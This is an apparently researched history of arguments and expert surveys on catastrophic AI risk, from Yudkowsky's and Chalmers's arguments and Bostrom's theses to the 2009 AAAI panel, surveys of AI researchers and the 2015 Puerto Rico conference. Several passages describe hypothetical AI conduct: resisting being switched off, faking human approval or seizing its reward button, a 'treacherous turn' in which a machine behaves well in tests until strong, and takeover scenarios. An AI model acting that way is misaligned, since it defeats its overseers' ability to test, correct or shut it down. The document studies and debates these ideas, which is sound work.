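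Yudkowsky devotes much of the early part of the draft to warning readers against guessing a machine's motives by imagining themselves in its place. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. When they retold the stories, they tended to describe Uncomp as if it had human limits, such as attending to one thing at a time. Another group did the same, more strongly, with stories about God, even though its members said they believed God had no such limits.

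Yudkowsky applied this caution to predictions of doom as well. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but there is no reason to expect one unless the superintelligence wants to make it. He called the inference from ability to action the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", and one of his examples is the argument that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity. That argument also needs a premise about what the AI would be trying to do.

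His own answer was that builders may wrongly believe they have given a machine good aims. He took his example from Hibbard, the Wisconsin scientist who later criticised the AAAI panel for calming the public. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, and then using what they learned to set the goal of more intelligent machines. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by pleasing people. A far more powerful machine might instead fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. The builders would get no warning from their tests, because the machine could not do this during testing.

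Hibbard replied that one of Yudkowsky's supporting analogies did not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He also pointed to his own later scheme, in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. That would solve the problem of the pictures of smiles, provided the machine could not fake the agreement or force people to give it. Yudkowsky thought a machine much cleverer than its makers might well be able to do so, so he rejected any design that relies on people keeping a "reward button" out of the machine's reach.

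The other half of Yudkowsky's argument is about speed. In the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, whether the chain reaction died out or grew depended on how many further neutrons each neutron released on average. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might work in a similar way. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 others, a single improvement produces about 1,667 in total (1 ÷ 0.0006) and the process dies out. If it leads to 1.0006 others, the expected total has no limit. A small design change could therefore turn slow progress into explosive progress, even after years of slow research.

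The analogy shows only that such a jump is possible. Physicists can measure the ratio for a pile of uranium, but nobody had measured one for AI research, and it might fall as the easy improvements ran out. The economist Robin Hanson argued similarly in a long 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) described the returns on reinvesting intelligence as a set of open questions. He had earlier called large jumps probable, but both times he was more careful than Good, who had called the explosion unquestionable.

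The chapter's critics also complained that it was too vague to use. A version appeared in 2012 as Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with a response by Colin Allen, one of the two machine-ethics specialists who had noticed that the AAAI panel included nobody from their field. Allen compared the advice to "buy low, sell high". He objected that Yudkowsky told readers to flash forward to a superhuman machine without explaining how it would be developed, and he thought the risks would depend on how that happened. A machine descended from driverless cars might fail quite differently from one descended from military robots.

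Allen was right that the route to AI matters, but neither he nor Yudkowsky foresaw that it would be deep learning, which relies on backpropagation (a way of adjusting a neural network's connections to reduce its errors). Yudkowsky had compared early faith in networks trained this way to alchemy, and Allen wrote that a warning against relying on backpropagation would hardly be news. The example of the smiles has held up better than either remark because it concerns a goal that a machine learns from training examples.

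### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, put the intelligence explosion into numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. His *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) takes up 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" a machine more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

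1. People will build AI before long, unless what Chalmers calls a "defeater" gets in the way.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries at most.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers gives three kinds: disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of inclination to build the machines, and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because if a defeater could be anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be almost trivial. If machines turn out to be unable to design much better machines, that does not count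 as a defeater, and the third premise is false.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a copy would be AI. Some philosophers object that the copy would have no real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but he also avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had understanding or consciousness. He says he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he puts the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

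Most of the doubt concerns the third premise. Chalmers defends it with what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains in design ability shrink with each generation, the series can level off well short of superintelligence, as in the case above where capability never reached two and a half times its starting level. Hanson's point about bursts of improvement running out is therefore also an objection to Chalmers.

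The journal published a long series of commentaries on Chalmers's paper in 2012. In his commentary, Hanson agreed that mental capacities would grow vastly within centuries, but he thought Chalmers had added little, because a simple extrapolation of past growth gives the same forecast. He also thought that conflicts between people and more capable machines would resemble familiar conflicts between generations.

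Chalmers had already answered the point about extrapolation in his 2010 paper. He distrusted forecasts from hardware trends because he thought the real obstacle was finding the right software, and he wanted an argument whose premises people could attack one at a time. It is harder to say whether Hanson's comparison with generations holds. Children inherit their biology and much of their upbringing from their parents, and a machine need not inherit either. Yudkowsky had made this point when he wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

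Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics in Brussels, argued in another commentary that intelligence could not take off inside a closed system, because it develops through constant sensing and movement in the world. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people and machines instead. Chalmers's premises don't require a closed system, and an AI could have cameras and a laboratory. But if each generation of machines has to learn from experiments that take months, the next might not follow "soon after." Yudkowsky had tried to answer a similar worry in his draft by arguing that physical work need not be slow, since molecules interact in tiny fractions of a second, but his example depended on molecular machines that nobody had built.

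Even if every premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion is true, it does not follow that the explosion would be dangerous. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among its possible results. An argument for expecting the bad outcomes also needs a premise about the machines' goals.

### Bostrom on goals, and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom tried to supply this in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 paper in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis, a more careful version of Omohundro's drives, is that agents with very different final goals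 would mostly have reason to seek some of the same intermediate things, such as their own survival and more resources.

An old line of thought in moral philosophy conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral truths, and any sufficiently rational being would discover them and act on them, then a superintelligent machine would be good. This argument requires both that moral truths exist and that knowing them is enough to make someone act on them, but a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Bostrom added that if full rationality includes caring about morality, a machine might lack rationality in that sense and still be extremely good at planning, which is all it would need to be dangerous.

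Non-specialists have often been willing to grant this part of the case. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step in the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The most systematic examination came later, in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), which considered moral realism, self-referential goals, an objection from physics due to Max Tegmark, and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström found the criticisms far from conclusive but thought they called for some humility about predictions based on the theory. Self-referential goals do produce exceptions. For example, a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid won't stay superintelligent for long if it can achieve that goal.

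Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the pieces together. Brundage (2015), who reviewed it for the journal *Futures*, describes three rough parts, on how superintelligence might arise, on why the default outcome is dangerous and on what people could do about it. The central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine intelligence may at some point go from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps quickly.
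2. If that happens quickly, the first project to get there may gain a lead large enough to let its machine take control of the world.
3. By the orthogonality thesis, the machine's final goal need not be anything people value, and simple goals are easier to program than human values are.
4. By instrumental convergence, a machine with such a goal would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit and to stop people from interfering.
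5. People therefore face an existential catastrophe by default, unless they solve the problem of control before the machine exists.

One objection to the third step is that orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, while engineers choose and test their designs and would be unlikely to release a machine with a lethal goal. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections by a computer scientist who thinks most of them fail, lists a version of this one, that nobody picks an AI at random from the space of possible minds. Bostrom answered this objection with what he called the treacherous turn. A clever machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak, because bad behaviour would lead people to correct it or shut it down. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be poor evidence of whether a machine was safe, since a dangerous machine would be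 about as likely to show it as a safe one.

This is a good reason not to rely entirely on testing, but it is weaker support for the words "by default". It explains how a dangerous machine could pass, but not how often builders would produce one, and in 2014 nobody had much evidence on that. The reply also applies only to machines that already understand they are being tested and plan around it. Builders might catch a bad goal earlier, in a system too simple to hide it. Bostrom's case is strongest if the first step is right about speed, because a fast rise leaves little time to catch anything.

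### How much of this the AAAI panel answered

When the AAAI panel met in February 2009, Omohundro's paper and Yudkowsky's chapter were already in print. Chalmers and Bostrom had not yet published the works discussed here, so the panel could not have answered those works directly. The table compares the main claims with what the chairs reported.

| Claim | The panel's published position |
|---|---|
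| Human-level AI will probably come within centuries (Chalmers) | Progress so far was slow and somewhat disappointing; no dates |
| Better-than-human machines would soon lead to far better ones (Good, Yudkowsky, Chalmers) | Overall scepticism; some members wanted a clearer definition |
| A machine with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control; no answer to the reasoning |
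| A machine may pass its tests and still have the wrong aim (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | A call for more research on understanding and verifying complex systems |

The panel directly opposed the second claim. If its members were right, Chalmers's third premise fails and Bostrom's argument is much weaker. But the closest the interim report comes to giving a reason is AI's slow pace, which is no objection to Chalmers because he didn't expect early dates either.

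Doubts about an intelligence explosion hardly affect Omohundro's argument. His robot needs a goal, a model of the world that includes its off switch, and some way to keep staff from using the switch. It need not be superintelligent, although a more capable robot would do more damage. The panel rejected the conclusion that people would lose control on a large scale, but that leaves open the possibility that they would lose control of particular systems on a small scale.

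The two sides were closer on the fourth claim than the word "scepticism" suggests. Yudkowsky hoped that a machine could prove its own changes safe before making them, much as engineers use computer-checked proofs to show that a chip works. Omohundro later proposed building a series of provably safe systems first. The panel also wanted more research on verification. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's sceptical sentences in a passage on people who deny AI risk but leaves out its call for research, which makes the panel look more dismissive than it was.

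### Journals, proceedings and edited volumes

None of the works described here appeared at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In January 2006, Yudkowsky looked for major works on catastrophic risk from AI and found none to cite. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that discussion of the singularity had mostly taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, and he guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. The exceptions he named include Bostrom, Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. A few university researchers were therefore discussing the subject in public well before the AAAI panel.

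The fullest printed exchange between believers and sceptics was in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume that also included the panel's interim report. The contents list on *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a page by Eric Steinhart, one of the volume's editors, has 19 chapters after the introduction, 17 of them with at least one commentary. The editors placed the panel's report in a part called "Skepticism", next to chapters with titles such as "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" (a matter of faith rather than reason). The volume's page, *Singularity Hypotheses*, carries a recommendation from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, who praised the range of views without taking a side.

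The editors of the volume made it easy to find objections, but the circle of contributors was small. Vinge wrote three of the commentaries, Hanson wrote two, and Yudkowsky contributed a chapter and a commentary on a sceptic's chapter. His colleagues at the institute wrote two more chapters. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that an intelligence explosion might follow human-level AI fairly quickly. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are hard to write down, and suggested starting from what people would want under ideal conditions. Allen complained that Yudkowsky's chapter cited nothing more recent than 2004. The likely reason is that it was largely the 2006 draft, with the same opening lines, so a count of publications would include the same arguments twice.

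Specialist meetings were another outlet for the subject. Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, lists a conference in Oxford in December 2012 on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published a special volume of papers on that theme, including a longer treatment of the chess robot. The journal is academic, but editors of a special volume on the risks of AGI already consider the topic worth discussing, so acceptance there is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

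In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected listeners to accept the problem and start designing safer systems. Instead, some stood up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming. He was describing his own opponents and may have remembered the worst of them best, but his account still suggests that many people in the field thought little of his argument.

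Academic publication doesn't make an author disinterested. Chalmers had thought about these ideas since he was a student, but he says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to develop them. Yudkowsky worked for an organisation that existed to deal with the danger he described, and his chapter appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers have a conflict of interest when they dismiss the risk, because their careers and shares depend on unobstructed development. The same standard applies to people who affirm the risk and whose institutes depend on concern about it.

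The publisher had a commercial interest too. When Omohundro's article on how to make AI safe came out in 2014, Taylor & Francis used fear of AI to advertise the journal, with a press release headed *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*. This does not affect whether the robot in the article would have a reason to avoid being unplugged. A reader can work through the argument's four steps, object to the jump from consistent preferences to self-protection, and judge whether it holds without knowing who paid Omohundro.

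## Surveys of AI researchers, 2009 to 2016

In about 1972, Donald Michie, a pioneer of British AI research, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his very short report. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. Michie gave no exact counts, but his poll is decent evidence that some working computer scientists took the danger seriously decades before today's AI companies existed.

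### Two conference polls, 2009 and 2011

In March 2009, a few weeks after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, three researchers questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), all 21 had thought about the subject before and 17 were actively doing AI research. The researchers adapted their method from surveys of experts in other fields, in particular one on how airborne particles affect the climate (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*, the journal version).

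Most of the 21 AGI-09 respondents expected human-level AI within decades. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that collects such forecasts, gives their median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. They saw a 10 per cent chance of this by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, by contrast, 41 per cent of 123 voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. The Dartmouth question set a higher standard, but few people there worked on general AI, whereas the AGI-09 respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about it.

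Respondents to the Washington questionnaire also estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company. This is the only survey of the period discussed here that linked the danger to commerce. Four people put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for each developer, so most of the group thought it mattered who built the machine. Some worried more about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it.

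Another question was what would happen if AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year (on some forms a typing error turned this into $1 billion). The respondents' dates changed by only a few years. Some thought so much money would slow the work because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers very likely sincere, since these researchers would have gained most from the funding. That inference is reasonable for the answers about money, but it does not extend to the respondents' warnings, because a researcher may gain attention by describing a technology as dangerously powerful.

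The second poll took place on 16 January 2011 at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41 per cent. Respondents estimated when a machine would exist that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. Two respondents thought that such a machine would never exist.

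When respondents divided 100 per cent among five possible outcomes, they put most weight on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the conference had not split into optimists and pessimists. Respondents rated industry, academia and the military about equally likely to build such a machine first. If companies were already claiming that they alone were about to build one, the claim had made little impression on this audience.

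Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics, but the sample included six philosophers and eight people in AI and robotics, so only a very large difference would have been detectable. They told readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because the respondents were self-selected.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

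The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to survey more widely in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses (31 per cent). To avoid phrases associated with a particular camp, they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is close to how this report uses "human-level machine intelligence", though Müller and Bostrom later admitted that "most professions" is ambiguous, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

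Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that such a machine would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. Then, assuming the machine existed, they divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows median dates and average probabilities.

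| Group | Responses | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
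| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed about dates but disagreed sharply about catastrophe. People from the AGI conferences thought an existential catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. It is doubtful that the AGI group's belief that the machines were coming soon explains this, given the Thessaloniki group's answers. The Thessaloniki group were mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, and their 50 per cent date was eight years later than the AGI group's. They gave the two bad outcomes a combined 35 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the AGI group, 21 per cent among the most-cited authors and 19 per cent in the Greek association.

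Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description fits the AGI group badly, since by their own account the vast majority of its members did technical work. Conference attendance distinguishes the groups at least as well, since the two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom's institute had organised or hosted. The groups also disagreed about how AI might arrive. When asked which approaches would contribute most, 46 per cent of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), compared with none of the most-cited authors.

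### How much the choice of respondents matters

Selection bias arises when the way people enter a sample is related to the opinions being measured. It could have entered this survey both when Müller and Bostrom chose which groups to invite and when people in those groups chose whether to reply.

Counting only the 29 most-cited authors lowers the average probability of an existential catastrophe from 18 to 8 per cent. The combined probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls from 31 to 21 per cent, so the paper's headline figure of about one in three becomes about one in five. The median probability that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of reaching human level drops from 75 to 50 per cent. The predicted dates for reaching human level change much less. The date for a 50 per cent chance moves ten years later, to 2050, and the date for a 90 per cent chance moves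 five years earlier, to 2070.

Part of the effect comes from unequal response rates. The AGI group made up 20 per cent of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who answered. If each group counted in proportion to its invitations, the average for existential catastrophe would be about 12 per cent:

*(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) ÷ 549 ≈ 12*

This calculation assumes that the people who ignored the survey would have answered like those in their group who replied, and there are reasons to doubt that. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had been a main speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to take part, writing, “I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire.” The letter to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, which includes the word "Dangers". This may have led some recipients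 who thought the subject silly to ignore the survey.

Müller and Bostrom checked whether sceptics had been less likely to reply. They picked 28 people who had not responded, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the most-cited list, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level machines earlier than their group had, so there was no sign that sceptics about timing had declined to answer. But three answers are very few, and the comparison covered timing rather than the chance of catastrophe. The average estimate of that chance across all hundred most-cited authors would be 2.3 per cent if the 71 who did not answer at first had all said zero, and 16.5 per cent if they had all said 20 per cent.

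The average may also hide a wide spread of opinion, as the AAAI chairs' word "overall" may have. With only 29 respondents, two answers of 90 per cent would account for about six of the average's eight percentage points.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. Their answers are plainly the ones to use for estimating what eminent AI researchers thought, but it's less clear that they were better judges of the danger. A person can earn thousands of citations for work on image recognition without thinking about how a much more capable machine might behave. The people at the AGI conferences had probably thought about it more, but their answers were subject to selection bias, since many were there because they already believed such machines were possible.

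Even the lower figure, these authors' average estimate, was an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if human-level machines arrive. That is compatible with the AAAI panel's scepticism, since it means catastrophe is unlikely, but much less compatible with the panel's advice to reassure the public, because few people would find those odds reassuring.

Dreyfus's complaint about the questionnaire itself is harder to test. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a similar objection to a 2023 survey, that asking researchers for a probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the survey asked about comparable outcomes in four wordings, with a median answer of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the fourth. So the exact wording mattered little, but all four wordings raised the subject. Someone who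 would never have mentioned extinction unprompted may still write down 5 per cent when asked for a number.

### Machine-learning authors and AAAI Fellows in 2016

A 2016 survey reached people much further from Bostrom's circle. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted all 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) responded between May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, and the team paid people for completing it, both of which should have brought in more people who were indifferent to the subject. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, though the two groups could still have differed in how much they worried about AI.

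Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast was 122 years. The 77-year gap between the forecasts for two such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

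The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The median chance given to an intelligence explosion, in which machines become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, was also 10 per cent. Nearly half (48 per cent) wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 per cent wanted less. Respondents answered after Bostrom's book and the 2015 open letter had made the subject famous, so the results can't show what machine-learning researchers believed before then. They do suggest that the 8 per cent given by the most-cited authors in 2013 was not an outlier, although that figure is an average and these are medians.

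Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and had signed the 2015 letter, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's results came from an unrepresentative sample. In March 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom had defined it. More than nine in ten of those who replied said that it was over 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not see a threat.

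Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of Grace's co-authors, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger. Müller and Bostrom's figures support this. The most-cited authors' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's poll. Someone with that view would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years" and could still have put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 per cent. Walsh noticed that the two surveys look similar if Etzioni's question is read as asking for the date by which the chance reaches 90 per cent.

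Etzioni was right to be suspicious of the sample, because including the other three groups more than doubles the estimated probability of catastrophe. But he then tested the predicted dates, which depend much less on who answers. To conclude from distant dates that there was no threat, he also had to assume that a danger more than 25 years away can wait. Some of the Fellows may well have held that view, but he did not ask them about it.

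The latest of these surveys, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10 per cent of those invited responded, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

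### Employers and stakes

Two of the surveys recorded where people worked. Of the 21 respondents in Washington in 2009, 11 were at universities, most of them doctoral students. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three did so at information-technology organisations, two worked for major corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent lawyer. Grace and colleagues used public sources such as personal websites to find that 82 per cent of their respondents worked in academia and 21 per cent in industry, with some working in both. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only for a person's field, and Müller and Bostrom only for an academic discipline, so neither survey distinguished academics from people in industry.

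None of the four surveys broke down its main results on danger by employer. Comparing company staff with academics would have been the most useful test of whether companies created the concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, compared the two groups in interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier labs. But people who expect such growth may choose to work at those labs, and the findings cannot be applied to 2013, when most of the labs did not exist.

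The 2016 survey allows a rough minimum for the share of respondents outside industry who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more. The median was 5 per cent, so at least half of all respondents gave that chance or higher. Even if the 21 per cent with industry jobs all belonged to that half, at least 29 per cent of all respondents would have worked outside industry and given 5 per cent or more. They would make up about 37 per cent of the respondents outside industry (29 ÷ 79).

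There is less evidence from the years before Google bought DeepMind, but it supports the same conclusion. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers, and most of its members seem unlikely to have had a stake in an AI company in April 2013. Only a tenth of them replied, and those who did gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 6 per cent. Employment is an imperfect guide to a person's financial interests. A professor may own shares, advise a company or hope to sell one, and none of the surveys' published background questions covered such interests.

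The people running the surveys had a professional interest in AI risk. Bostrom was collecting material for a book on the dangers of superintelligence, and three of the 2016 survey's five authors, including Grace and Dafoe, had posts at his institute. Müller and Bostrom concluded that their results were "reason enough" for research into the possible impact of superintelligence, the kind of research the institute did.

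## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

AI risk reached a general audience in 2014, mostly through people who did not build AI. That year three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article on the subject with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The University of Georgia's AI institute quoted from it in its *Newsletter 2015* (2015). The four argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They wrote that humanity was responding to AI more or less as if aliens had announced they would arrive in a few decades and we had replied that we would leave the lights on.

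In October 2014 Elon Musk told a symposium at MIT that AI was "our biggest existential threat" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Will the machines take over*). He compared developing it to summoning a demon and, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like summoning the demon* (2014), called for international regulation.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reports that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought the book important and that Bill Gates recommended it. Brundage found it clearer and more rigorous than anything earlier on the subject. Within AI, its reputation was mixed at best. Khatchadourian noticed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in the field. Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher,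 said the dispute was really about religion, much as Horvitz had in 2009.

### A closed meeting on four themes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been planning a conference for at least six months without telling the press. About 70 people met at a hotel in San Juan on 2 January 2015, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of 11. Six were professors, including Russell, Selman and Tegmark. The other five worked for Google (DeepMind's three founders and research director Peter Norvig) or Microsoft (Horvitz). Selman and Horvitz, the chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel, therefore both helped to plan the meeting.

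FLI admitted no reporters and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. FLI stated the rule more strictly, promising not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Most speakers later agreed to publish their slides. The programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for those by Musk or by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the only speaker from a large AI company. This leaves a gap in the record of what companies told the academics in private.

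The formal sessions took up 15 hours. After an opening session with one talk on each theme, each theme had three hours to itself.

| Theme | Opening talk | Speakers in the three-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | Erik Brynjolfsson (MIT) | Andrew McAfee (MIT), James Manyika (McKinsey), Michael Osborne (Oxford) |
| Human-level AI: how and when | Richard Sutton (Alberta) | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dileep George (Vicarious, an AI start-up), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) |
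| Intelligence explosion | Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Nick Bostrom (Oxford), Bart Selman (Cornell), Jaan Tallinn (Skype), Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla) |
| Law and ethics | Ryan Calo (Washington) | Joshua Greene (Harvard), Heather Roff Perkins (Denver), David Vladeck (Georgetown) |

About a quarter of the formal time went to the intelligence explosion and about three quarters to jobs, law and the routes to human-level AI. The organisers kept the subjects apart, asking people in the session on human-level AI to save questions about machines' goals for later that day. There was some overlap, because the lawyers were also to discuss how to make autonomous systems do what people want, but their session started from liability. In the programme's example, self-driving cars halve the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, and the manufacturers receive 16,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. Each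 afternoon also left more than two hours for the beach or for informal groups, whose topics the programme doesn't list.

A quarter is no more than the subject received in 2009, when one of the AAAI panel's three subgroups dealt with the pace of progress and the control of AI. The speakers differed more. Neither Bostrom nor Vinge had been on the AAAI panel, but in San Juan Bostrom gave a talk, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the discussion that followed. Two of the panel's critics, Wallach and Hibbard, also attended.

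The session on the intelligence explosion was titled "science or fiction?", but most of the questions set for it assumed an explosion and were about what would follow and what people could do about it. Hanson, who had argued for years that bursts of self-improvement run out, was on the economics panel instead.

### Selman on what had changed since 2009

Selman spoke in that session, and his slides are the best evidence of how opinion had changed, because he had co-chaired the panel that said there was little to fear. He recalled that in 2009 the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Panel members had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped'". Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

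His recollection that the 2009 panel saw "no high urgency" is milder than the panel's own text, which expressed overall scepticism about losing control. He also left out its advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. If anything, the field had further to move than his slide suggests.

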